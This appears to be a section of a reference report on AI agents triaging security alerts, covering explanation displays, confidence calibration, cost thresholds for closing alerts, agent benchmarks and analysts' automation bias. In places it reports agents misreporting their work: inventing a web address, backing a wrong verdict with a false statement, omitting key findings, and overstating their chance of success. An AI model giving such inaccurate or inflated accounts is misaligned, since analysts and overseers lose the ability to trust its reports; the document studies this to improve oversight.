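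People's trust in the agent did not track how well they performed with it. With unmanned vehicles, people trusted the agent's suggestions more when they saw both reasons and uncertainty than when they saw only the plan. With the squad's robot, trust was highest when the display showed predicted outcomes and fell slightly when it also showed uncertainty. In the convoy experiment, people wrongly accepted the fewest suggestions with the display they trusted least. A SOC could therefore pick the wrong display if it chose by asking analysts how much they trusted each one.

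Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the model, report in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, and that people found transparent agents more trustworthy. They draw on two research projects, while Bhaskara covers a wider set of experiments and finds no clear answer on how much information to show. Bhaskara's conclusion fits the detailed results better.

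These findings apply only partly to a SOC. In the first experiment on unmanned vehicles, the agent's recommendation was sometimes wrong, but the supporting information was always accurate, so participants could use it to catch a bad plan. A language-model agent can support a wrong verdict with a false statement, as Gemini did with the codename. Reading the agent's reasons more carefully may not help in that case.

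Analysts also face many more cases than the participants, who considered one plan or route at a time. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from a single SOC over four years, or nearly 79,000 a day. Even after filtering, an analyst may have hundreds of cases to review. Bhaskara notes that researchers had not yet tested whether time pressure or a heavier workload would weaken the benefits of transparency.

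In the convoy study, showing the age of a report cancelled the benefit of giving a reason, even though the age was accurate and relevant. The researchers thought it had created ambiguity, perhaps because participants did not know what a report from an hour ago implied. On FIN-07, "last updated 26 hours ago" beside the change calendar could cause the same confusion. A label such as "may not include changes made today" makes the effect of the delay clear.

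### A paragraph or a list for FIN-07

Suppose that the agent reports its findings on FIN-07 in a fluent paragraph:

> Ngrok started on FIN-07 at 21:40 and opened a tunnel to an outside service. The clerk had gone home, no maintenance was planned, and no other computers are affected. The activity is probably malicious.

The same findings could appear as a list in which each claim has a link to a record:

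| Claim | Record |
|---|---|
| Ngrok started at 21:40 under the clerk's account | Log entry from FIN-07 |
| The program's file arrived at 21:29 | Log entry from FIN-07 |
| 40 megabytes have gone out through the tunnel | Firewall log for the connection |
| No other computer contacted the service in the past 30 days | Log search, with its query and empty result |
| The change calendar lists no work for FIN-07 | This week's calendar page |
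| The clerk was not at the computer | None; inferred from usual working hours |

The list makes it harder to overstate a finding. "No maintenance was planned" means only that the calendar showed none, and the analyst knows that the calendar is incomplete. The evidence for "No other computers are affected" is that no others contacted one service, which does not rule out an intruder on the payroll server. The list also shows that the agent assumed the clerk was absent.

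Like a screenshot, a link can still point to a genuine record that does not support the claim. The model might also invent a reference. To prevent that, the tools can give every result an identifier, and the software can reject any claim whose identifier or quoted value does not appear in the trace. This check would have caught the web address that the university's agent made up, but it would not detect that an otherwise accurate list leaves out the most important fact.

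The closest evidence on time comes from *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), in which 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. With two or three sentences of written reasons, they took an average of 16.7 seconds per alert and were right 71% of the time. With a confidence bar and expandable reasons, they took 19.1 seconds and were right 82% of the time. With statements of what would have changed the result, they took 21.2 seconds, were right 78% of the time, and had the highest workload. With only a confidence bar, they took 18.4 seconds and were right 65% of the time, the lowest accuracy of the four.

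Written reasons were therefore the quickest to use, but novices tended to trust them too much. The bar with expandable reasons took 2.4 seconds longer per alert, which would add 20 minutes over 500 alerts. The study was small, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the recommendations preliminary. None of the four styles linked claims to records, so a list like the one for FIN-07 might take longer to use.

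These times also cover only simple alerts with the relevant details on the screen. Checking a paragraph on a real case takes longer because the analyst has to find the records first. If each of the six claims about FIN-07 took a minute to look up, checking the paragraph would take six minutes. The list is slower to read but should be much quicker to check, so it saves time only if analysts check the claims.

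### How much detail to show

The main argument for showing less detail is that analysts have limited attention. Rastogi and colleagues use the term "explanation friction" for a mismatch between an explanation and what the analyst can use at that moment, such as a long text when the analyst has seconds to decide. They propose short explanations for first-line analysts and urgent alerts, and fuller ones for specialists and later investigation. The convoy experiment and the unused bar charts also suggest that adding information can be useless or harmful.

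However, first-line analysts decide which alerts to close, and a closed alert may never reach a specialist. Rastogi and colleagues warn that these analysts might trust an authoritative explanation they do not fully understand. Urgent alerts are also the most likely to lead to a disruptive step, such as isolating a payroll computer. A short explanation suits an analyst who has to act quickly, but it also makes a hasty mistake harder to notice.

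The argument for showing more detail is that analysts cannot tell what a short summary omits, so they cannot correct it. Omissions were common in Google's experiment. Colleagues who reopen a case after a break-in also need the searches and records, including those that seemed unimportant at the time.

A layered display addresses much of both arguments by showing a few claims first and keeping the records and the full trace one click away. Participants in Rajhans's study liked this arrangement, but people do not always open the lower layers. When participants had only a confidence bar, 42% said they glanced at it and rarely inspected the details. Anything that could reverse the verdict should therefore appear in the first layer, even if it makes the display longer. On FIN-07, that includes the assumption about the clerk and the fact that the calendar is the only evidence for "no planned work".

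How much the first layer shows can also depend on the decision. Two or three linked claims may be enough to close a familiar harmless alert, but the analyst should see the whole list before approving the isolation of FIN-07. In both cases, the agent can leave the complete trace out of view as long as the SOC stores it with the ticket.

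## How should an agent report its confidence and the gaps in its search?

Suppose an agent closes a tunnel alert with the note "97% confident, benign". The analyst could read that figure as any of these statements:

- **Probability of attack:** given the evidence so far, there is a 3% chance that this alert is an attack.
- **Completeness of the search:** the agent has looked at 97% of the places where an attack would have left traces.
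- **Track record:** when the agent closed alerts like this one in the past, it was right 97% of the time.

The three can differ widely. On FIN-07, the agent might put the probability of attack at 50% after searching every relevant log except the payroll server's, and it might have handled only six tunnel alerts before. An analyst who knows all this can see that examining the server might settle the question, and that the 50% is based on little experience. An analyst given only the 50% would know neither, and the confidence field in STIX holds only one number.

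*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) scored verdicts and searches separately for an agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. It used 794 staged investigations based on past incidents, of which 475 were attacks. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks but reported only 41.9% of the findings that required a search beyond the alert itself. (The paper's figures for the four types of attack average nearer 34%.) For malicious programs, it recognised 96.3% of the attacks and reported 18.0% of the findings. The log it searched records requests to the cloud service, but not what runs inside a machine. An agent can therefore reach a correct verdict and still miss many of the findings, which matters to whoever has to find out what the attacker did next.

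### What calibration means

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Checking this requires a collection of verdicts with known outcomes, not just a single alert.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) calculates it by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. In each band, it takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

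ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |share correct − average confidence|)

In an invented example, an agent gives 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, so the stated confidence differs from the agent's actual accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. A perfectly calibrated agent would score 0, and one that always stated 100% confidence but was right 20% of the time would score 0.8.

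A low ECE does not make an agent useful. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites a SOC where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. An agent that gave every alert a 0.01% chance of being an attack would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the attacks. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

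ECE is also too coarse for a SOC at high confidence, because it puts verdicts at 91% and 99.99% in the same band. That difference can determine whether an alert is safe to close.

### How well calibrated are language models?

Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at CrowdStrike, in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a model on 388,336 Windows alerts that analysts at a large SOC had labelled. A common measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the word "malicious" or "benign". This measure was unreliable here because the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Once the reasoning had reached a conclusion, the model assigned nearly all the probability to the matching word, whether the conclusion was right or wrong.

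The researchers then used a second model to judge whether each verdict was correct. Without training, its scores clustered around 73%, so no cut-off could pick out the safest verdicts. Training on verdicts with known outcomes made the scores useful. The researchers set a cut-off at which 98% of the closed alerts were benign, the level at which the SOC's analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically. On alerts from a later week, the system closed 64.8% of the benign alerts, but 9.2% of all the alerts it closed were malicious, compared with the 2% the analysts had accepted.

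A simpler classifier that gave no reasoning held its precision at 98.3% on the later alerts, though it closed only 21.8% of the benign ones. A SOC that relies on calibrated confidence therefore has to keep checking that confidence against new outcomes.

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) found large calibration errors when GPT-4o extracted facts from threat reports. The model's expected calibration error (ECE), based on word probabilities, was between 0.13 and 0.28. Further training often made calibration worse. It raised ECE from 0.15 to 0.91 when the model named the software flaws that attack groups exploit.

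Most evidence on how confident agents say they are comes from outside security, and it suggests that they are overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models reviewed finished programming tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, compared with a true success rate of 35%. The average estimate was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with a true rate of 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 27%.

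An agent's confidence is even less reliable partway through the work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks were 77% confident on average at the halfway point, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. An analyst who checks a running investigation should give the agent's current confidence little weight.

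Searching may make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a small model got wrong both with and without tools. On a set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without tools and 95% after training to use web search. On a set of mathematics problems, training to run code lowered it from 97% to 87%. A log search returns exact records, as a program would, but the agent has to decide what to look for, as it does on the web.

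*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more overconfident on harder tasks, so an agent's stated confidence is probably least reliable on the alerts where an analyst most needs it. Models also tended to round their confidence to the nearest 5%, as people do, which is far too coarse for deciding which alerts to close.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's stated confidence can still be used to rank cases, but should not be read as a probability without recalibration, which means replacing each stated figure with the success rate observed at that figure. A SOC could sort its queue by the agent's confidence without relying on the exact numbers.

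Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for confidence that matched the outcome of text-based games. Their confidence then gave a usable early warning of which tasks an agent would fail, but not of which attempts at a task would fail. Models newer than those in these studies may be better calibrated, but a SOC can only find out by comparing confidence with outcomes on its own alerts.

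### When is it worth closing an alert unseen?

How sure an agent needs to be depends on the cost of each mistake. Closing an alert without review costs nothing if it is harmless and a great deal if it is an attack, so the average cost is the probability of attack times the cost of a miss. A review costs the same either way. If a review catches every attack, the SOC should close an alert unseen only if:

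probability of attack × cost of a miss < cost of a review

Suppose reviewing an alert costs $15 and missing an attack costs $50,000. Closing an alert without review would save money on average only if the chance of an attack were below 15 ÷ 50,000, or 0.03%, so the agent would have to be more than 99.97% sure the alert is benign. If the agent is 97% sure, the remaining 3% chance of an attack means that closing the alert saves $15 but costs $1,500 on average.

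*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a slightly different formula, which divides the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The formula differs because it counts the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless. With the prices above, the result is almost identical. In the paper's simulation, a miss costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%.

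Real reviews do not catch every attack. Begimher and colleagues estimate from operational data that second-tier analysts catch about 85–90% of attacks. If a review catches only a share *c*, the SOC pays for the review and still suffers the remaining misses. The condition for closing becomes:

probability of attack × *c* × cost of a miss < cost of a review

| Share of attacks a review catches | Close unseen below |
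|---|---|
| 100% | 0.030% |
| 90% | 0.033% |
| 85% | 0.035% |
| 50% | 0.060% |
| 10% | 0.300% |

The threshold rises as reviews get worse, because a poor review is worth less money. The alerts are no safer, though, and the SOC misses more attacks overall. The threshold rises slowly, and closing an alert at "97% sure" would make sense only if reviews caught fewer than one attack in a hundred.

The cost of a miss matters much more. The alert-screening survey cites an average data breach cost of $4.88 million, which lowers the threshold for a $15 review to 0.0003%, or about one in 325,000. But missing an alert doesn't always mean missing the attack, since many attacks raise several alerts and an analyst may see one of the others.

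Reviews may also cost more than $15. Khanna and colleagues estimate that a review takes about an hour. At $60 an hour, that would raise the threshold in the $50,000 example to 0.12%. Their SOC processes nearly a million events a quarter, so analysts can't review them all. When the queue is full, the cost of a review also includes any loss from leaving another alert unopened.

This may be why the SOC's analysts accepted automatic closing at 98% precision. If 2% of closed alerts are attacks and a review costs $15, automatic closing saves money only when a missed attack costs less than $750. The comparison is a little unfair, because 98% is an average over all closed alerts, and many of them are presumably much less likely to be attacks.

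A SOC would also struggle to prove that an agent meets a threshold of 0.03%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of closed alerts are attacks, analysts would have to review about 10,000 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks. At $15 per alert, that would cost $150,000, and the result would go out of date as the alerts changed.

### ALERT-BENCH: five agents and 1,247 alerts

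Missing an attack can do harm, so it is important to know what evidence agents accept before they close an alert. Tsegai and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with ALERT-BENCH, the test of five agent designs mentioned earlier. The agent receives one alert and must look for any further evidence in a working SIEM, using four kinds of search and a list of the computers. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the staged attack.

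All five designs ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and had the same tools, but they organised the investigation differently. The counts below for ReAct and Self-Refine are derived from the study's totals.

| Design | How it investigates | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (52%) |
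| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then answers its own checking questions | 158 (70%) |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. Self-Refine made most of its changes without reading any new records, so it was mainly reinterpreting those it had already read.

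Depending on the design, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one search that returned nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 misses followed investigations that found no records.

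This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise for other reasons. However, the study's counts also show that an empty search gave agents little reason to close an alert. The five designs closed a total of 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks, about the same as the share of attacks in the whole sample (18.0%).

The agents did not search harder before closing an alert either. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

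### Why "no records found" differs from "no attack found"

"No records found" is a statement about one search. "No attack found" implies that the agent looked where an attack would have left traces. A search can come back empty for several reasons:

- The activity did not happen.
- The agent searched for the wrong name, address or time.
- The machine does not send its logs to the SIEM.
- An attacker deleted the records.
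- The search failed, and the software reported the failure as an empty result.

Only the first is reassuring. How far an empty result should lower the probability of attack depends on how likely the search was to reveal one. If harmless activity would also have left the search empty, Bayes' rule becomes:

odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − chance that the search would have revealed an attack)

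Before the search, the chance of an attack on FIN-07 during the contractor's week is 10%. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to 1.1% if the search would reveal 90% of such attacks, and to 5.3% if it would reveal half of them. The payroll server's logs are missing, so a search of them would reveal no attacks and the chance would stay at 10%. To bring the chance below 0.03%, the agent would need to find nothing in a search that would reveal more than 99.7% of attacks.

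Nobody knows these chances exactly, but an agent can at least rule out the worst case with a control search, which looks for records that ought to exist. Before reporting that nobody reached the payroll server, it could search for any record from that server today. If that search is also empty, the logs are missing, and the report would read, "No connections from FIN-07 to the payroll server found. The SIEM holds no records from this server today, so this search cannot show whether anyone reached it." None of the five designs in ALERT-BENCH had a step for checking whether it had searched enough before treating an empty result as a reason to close the alert.

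Poor searches can also lead to needless action. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models in simulated incidents and found that they had looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5–54.2% of their containment actions.

### What AIDA changed

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which demands more evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. It divides the work into four roles:

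1. The Strategist, a language model, chooses the searches and commits to a proposed verdict, citing the records that support it.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and enters it in a permanent ledger as "records found", "empty" or "failed".
3. The Adversary, a language model, checks the proposed verdict against the ledger without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
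4. The Judge, also a language model, decides or orders another round of searches. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close, it needs a harmless explanation with evidence behind it, or a search complete enough to justify closing.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it found at least one record before every decision on an attack alert. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

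Of the alerts that AIDA closed, 0.7% were attacks. That is 23 times the 0.03% threshold, but attacks were far more common in the test than in most SOCs. If 0.01% of alerts were attacks and the miss rate stayed at 3.1%, about three in every million closed alerts would be attacks.

The improvement is large, but the adversarial debate does not seem to explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts, so the challenges removed false alarms but caught no missed attacks. In a smaller trial on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system (92.6%) while processing less than a fifth as much text.

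Some of the gain probably comes from the Strategist's instructions, which were to try other search terms after an empty result and not to treat an alert as benign just because it found no supporting events. The researchers did not test these instructions separately, so it is unclear how much they would have helped the other five designs.

An analyst who used the Adversary's own score to decide which closed alerts to recheck would have found none of the seven missed attacks. The Adversary rated the strength of each of its challenges from 0 to 1, and it gave 0.2 or less whenever the Judge upheld the verdict, including for all seven of those attacks.

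The attack in the test was also unusually easy to spot. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither fired on harmless activity in the sample. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The agents had no data on each rule's past accuracy, so they could not take it into account. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but they include the most serious step of the attack.

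Results were similar in a second staged attack, though the sample was small: AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337 alerts. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned nothing beyond the original alert, and all three language models accepted this as enough.

### The cost of hedging

An agent could avoid almost every wrong closure by calling each doubtful alert "uncertain". In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four models logs from two half-hour periods on a web server, one with an attack and one without, and ran each case 100 times. GPT-5-mini came close to this behaviour. It called the attack malicious in all 100 runs, but it called the harmless period uncertain in all 100. Qwen3 was more decisive and correctly called the harmless period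 benign in 85 runs, but it called the attack benign in 3.

Eilertsen and colleagues argue that avoiding wrong verdicts is worth some extra uncertainty. They are right at the prices used above, since reviewing 100 harmless alerts costs $1,500 and three missed attacks cost $150,000. But an agent that never closes a harmless alert saves the analyst no reviews and reduces their work only by collecting evidence.

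Analysts may also learn to ignore the label. In this test, every alert that GPT-5-mini labeled "uncertain" was harmless. An analyst who saw that every day would have good reason to close such alerts without reading them, much as the university's analysts deleted the agent's stated doubts before filing a report. The analyst would then miss a real attack that the agent had labeled "uncertain". The test involved no analysts, so it cannot show how quickly this would happen.

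One remedy is for the agent to say why its verdict is uncertain. Wei built this into CORTEX, a triage system that sorts unescalated alerts into expected behaviour, faulty rules, faulty data and "undetermined", for alerts with insufficient evidence. The last label is useful, but CORTEX counts undetermined alerts among those that need no action, so it treats them the same way as alerts shown to be harmless.

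CORTEX also escalates an alert if any one of its checks indicates that it should. This cautious rule can produce many false alarms. If a SOC had run all five ALERT-BENCH designs and escalated whenever any of them did, it would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts and raised 143 false alarms, whereas AIDA caught 218 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms.

An agent can use the closing threshold to decide which gaps to report first. If filling a gap could move the alert across the threshold, the gap belongs at the top of the report, along with the step that would fill it. Other gaps can stay in the trace. On FIN-07, missing logs from an office printer would not change the decision, but identifying the person at the far end of the tunnel could, so the report should begin: "The verdict is uncertain because nobody has confirmed who opened the tunnel. The next step is to call the contractor."

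## How does an agent's verdict change the analyst's judgement?

Analysts shift their judgement towards an agent's verdict after seeing it, even when it is wrong. The clearest evidence in security comes from a Microsoft trial that mixed false verdicts with true ones. Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack nearly three times as often as analysts who saw no verdict. False "malicious" verdicts made little measurable difference.

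Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability, so results from shopping or medicine are only a rough guide to a SOC.

### The Microsoft trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that triages emails which employees have reported as possible phishing. The trial had 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not malicious, with no "uncertain" option and no way to go back. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

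- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no sign of an agent.
- The Aware group (56) saw the emails the agent had called malicious first. Each email came with the agent's verdict and a short written reason.
- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The emails came from a set of 93, of which experts had judged 11 malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached a reason that suited a harmless email. For example, an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message received the reason the agent had given for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue contained four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one attack wrongly marked harmless, and one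 harmless email wrongly marked malicious.

Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which were the exact rates in these queues (4 of 5 and 19 of 20). They therefore knew more about the agent's reliability than most analysts do at work, and had reason to expect about one attack in every 20 emails the agent cleared.

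### Where the extra speed came from

Bono calculated from the Aware group's results that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group if they read only the emails that the agent called malicious. In the trial, the Aware group read all 25 emails, so nobody worked at that rate. In practice, the product itself closes the emails that the agent doesn't call malicious. Because 82 of the 93 emails were harmless, this spares analysts about seven emails in every eight. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this reduction in reading and 17% to the verdicts and explanations.

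The figure of 6.5 also depends on the agent making no mistakes. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right, the gain falls to 5.0 times. If, in addition, 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 12%, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

Accuracy rose by 77% on the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Much of this increase came from the agent's perfect record on the original emails, since an analyst who sees only real attacks cannot raise a false alarm. With the less accurate agent, the F1 score still rose by 48%, but analysts caught 70% of attacks, compared with 79% in the Control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

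The Aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email, about 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but the totals for 25 emails only make sense in minutes.) Bono interprets the extra time as a sign that analysts were investigating the agent's "malicious" verdicts, not just approving them. However, four of the five attacks were among the first five emails in the Aware group's queue, and people are often slower at the start of a new task. The Blind group's times could have shown whether this explains the difference, but Bono does not report them.

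Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that organisations using Microsoft's security assistant resolved incidents about 30% faster three months after adopting it. They did not measure whether the analysts' verdicts were right, and speed alone is weak evidence of how many attacks analysts missed.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who called it malicious | Control analysts who called it malicious |
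|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | 88% | 82% |
| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |

Correct "not malicious" verdicts from the agent saved analysts from many false alarms. But when the verdict was wrong, the Aware group missed 46% of the attacks (about 26 of 56 people), compared with 17% in the Control group (about 9 of 52).

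False "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, but the trial, with one such email per person, was too small to rule one out. The true effect could be anywhere from 13 points fewer false alarms to 25 points more. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did find an effect among inexperienced readers of brain scans. When software marked an aneurysm that was not there, they rated 23% of the scans as normal, compared with 63% without the software. Very experienced readers did not change their ratings.

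The university analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied behaved much like Bono's, accepting every benign verdict but overturning some malicious ones. One likely reason is that a malicious verdict gives analysts something to investigate, while they take a benign one as a sign that the work is finished.

Across all 25 emails, the Aware group caught about 81% of the attacks, about the same as the Control group. The verdicts mainly changed which attacks people missed. The Aware group wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless emails, less than half the Control group's rate. But the planted verdicts alone would have caught 80% of the attacks and flagged only 5% of the harmless emails, so checking every verdict added many false alarms and almost no detections.

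### Should people review what the agent has cleared?

Bono concludes that having analysts check emails the agent has called harmless brings little benefit, because they are likely to agree with it anyway. The trial supports this only for analysts who can see the verdict. Of 50 attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, analysts would catch about 27 if they saw the verdict, about 41 if they did not, and none if the product closed the emails itself.

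The table below is this reference's own calculation from Bono's figures. It assumes 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are attacks, and an agent that catches 80% of attacks and is right in 80% of its "malicious" verdicts.

| What analysts review | Attacks caught, of 120 | Harmless emails flagged | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only emails the agent called malicious | 84 | 13 | 6 |
| Every email, with all verdicts shown | 97 | 133 | 32 |
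| Every email, with "not malicious" verdicts hidden | 104 | 313 | 41 |

Analysts who review the cleared emails without seeing the agent's verdicts spend about 35 more hours and catch 20 more attacks. At $60 an hour, that is roughly $106 per additional attack caught. They also raise 300 more false alarms. If each false alarm took another half hour to resolve, the cost would rise to about $560 per attack, which is much less than the cost of a serious break-in. In this example, 2.7% of the cleared emails are attacks, far above the closing threshold of 0.03% in the earlier example.

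This calculation probably overstates the benefit. The planted misses were attacks that the real agent had recognised before its verdict was changed. Attacks that actually deceive the agent are probably harder for people too, so unprompted analysts might catch far fewer than 83% of them. A missed phishing email also often does little harm, and in this case an employee had already been suspicious enough to report it. The calculation still shows that agreement between analysts and the agent is a poor reason to stop reviewing, because the agent's verdict partly causes that agreement.

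### Less able or less suspicious?

An analyst might miss more attacks because the verdict makes it harder to tell attacks from harmless emails, or because it makes the analyst demand more evidence before calling anything malicious. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use it to measure how well people check automated work. The ability to tell the two kinds of email apart is called sensitivity, or d′:

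d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses at random has a d′ of 0. A second measure, the criterion, shows how much evidence a person wants before saying "malicious":

criterion = −½ × [z(share of attacks flagged) + z(share of harmless emails flagged)]

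A negative criterion means a readiness to raise the alarm, and a positive one means reluctance. Bono does not report either measure. Applied to the emails that the agent called "not malicious", the formulas give these results, which are again this reference's own calculation:

| Group | Attacks flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83% | 35% | 1.3 | −0.3 |
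| Aware | 54% | 14% | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Sensitivity was almost the same in both groups, but the criterion moved by about 0.8, so the verdict seems mainly to have made analysts less willing to call an email malicious. If so, teaching them to recognise phishing would not undo the effect. Telling them to be more suspicious would catch more of the wrongly cleared attacks but would bring back the false alarms.

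The result for sensitivity (d′) is uncertain. Each person saw only one wrongly cleared attack, so the calculation has to pool everyone's answers, which can distort d′ if some people are much better or more cautious than others. Even without that problem, the data are compatible with a true difference in d′ of up to about 0.7 in the Control group's favour or 0.4 in the Aware group's. The shift in the criterion is much clearer, with a likely range of 0.5 to 1.0.

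Some of that shift was reasonable. The Aware group knew that only about 5% of the cleared emails were attacks, and rarer attacks call for stronger evidence. The scoring also encouraged the shift. Participants earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a harmless email, so accepting every verdict on the 20 cleared emails would have earned 19 points. The groups' error rates imply averages of 18.5 points for the Aware group and 15.7 for the Control group. Accepting every verdict was also the quickest strategy, and pay depended on speed as well as points, so it paid better than checking. Analysts might defer less in a SOC, where a missed attack can cost thousands of times as much as a review.

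The order of the emails may also have contributed. The Aware group saw a run of mostly malicious emails, then a long run of mostly harmless ones, so they could have become less suspicious even without seeing the verdicts. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order, but Bono does not report how many of the wrongly cleared attacks that group missed. Bono also works for the company that sells the agent. But the trial included planted errors and Bono published an unfavourable result about them, which makes the trial more informative than most vendors' studies.

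### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran a study with Dropzone AI, which sells a SOC agent. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, but the Alliance says Dropzone had no influence on the content. The study randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts either by hand or with Dropzone's agent. One alert concerned public access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other failed logins to a Microsoft account service.

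Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that participants with the agent were 22–29% more accurate. The detailed figures in the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) show that these are percentage points. On the storage alert, 97% of participants with the agent reached the right conclusion, compared with 68% of those without it. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives 86% and 81% for the participants without the agent, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The Alliance's figures are more likely to be correct because they match the reported 22–29 range.

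Participants with the agent also finished the two alerts 45% and 61% faster than those working by hand. Their investigations became 16% less complete from the first alert to the second, compared with 29% for the manual group. The Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, although the second alert may have been harder to document.

None of this shows how people respond when the agent is wrong. The study covered escalated alerts in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding, and the Alliance's accounts describe no planted errors, so a participant who agreed with a correct agent without checking would have scored well. Confidence seems to have had little relation to accuracy, because both groups rated theirs between 3.6 and 3.7 on a four-point scale even though people working by hand were wrong about a third of the time. This is a better reading of the similar ratings than Virtualization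 Review's, which takes them as a sign that the agent did not cause over-reliance.

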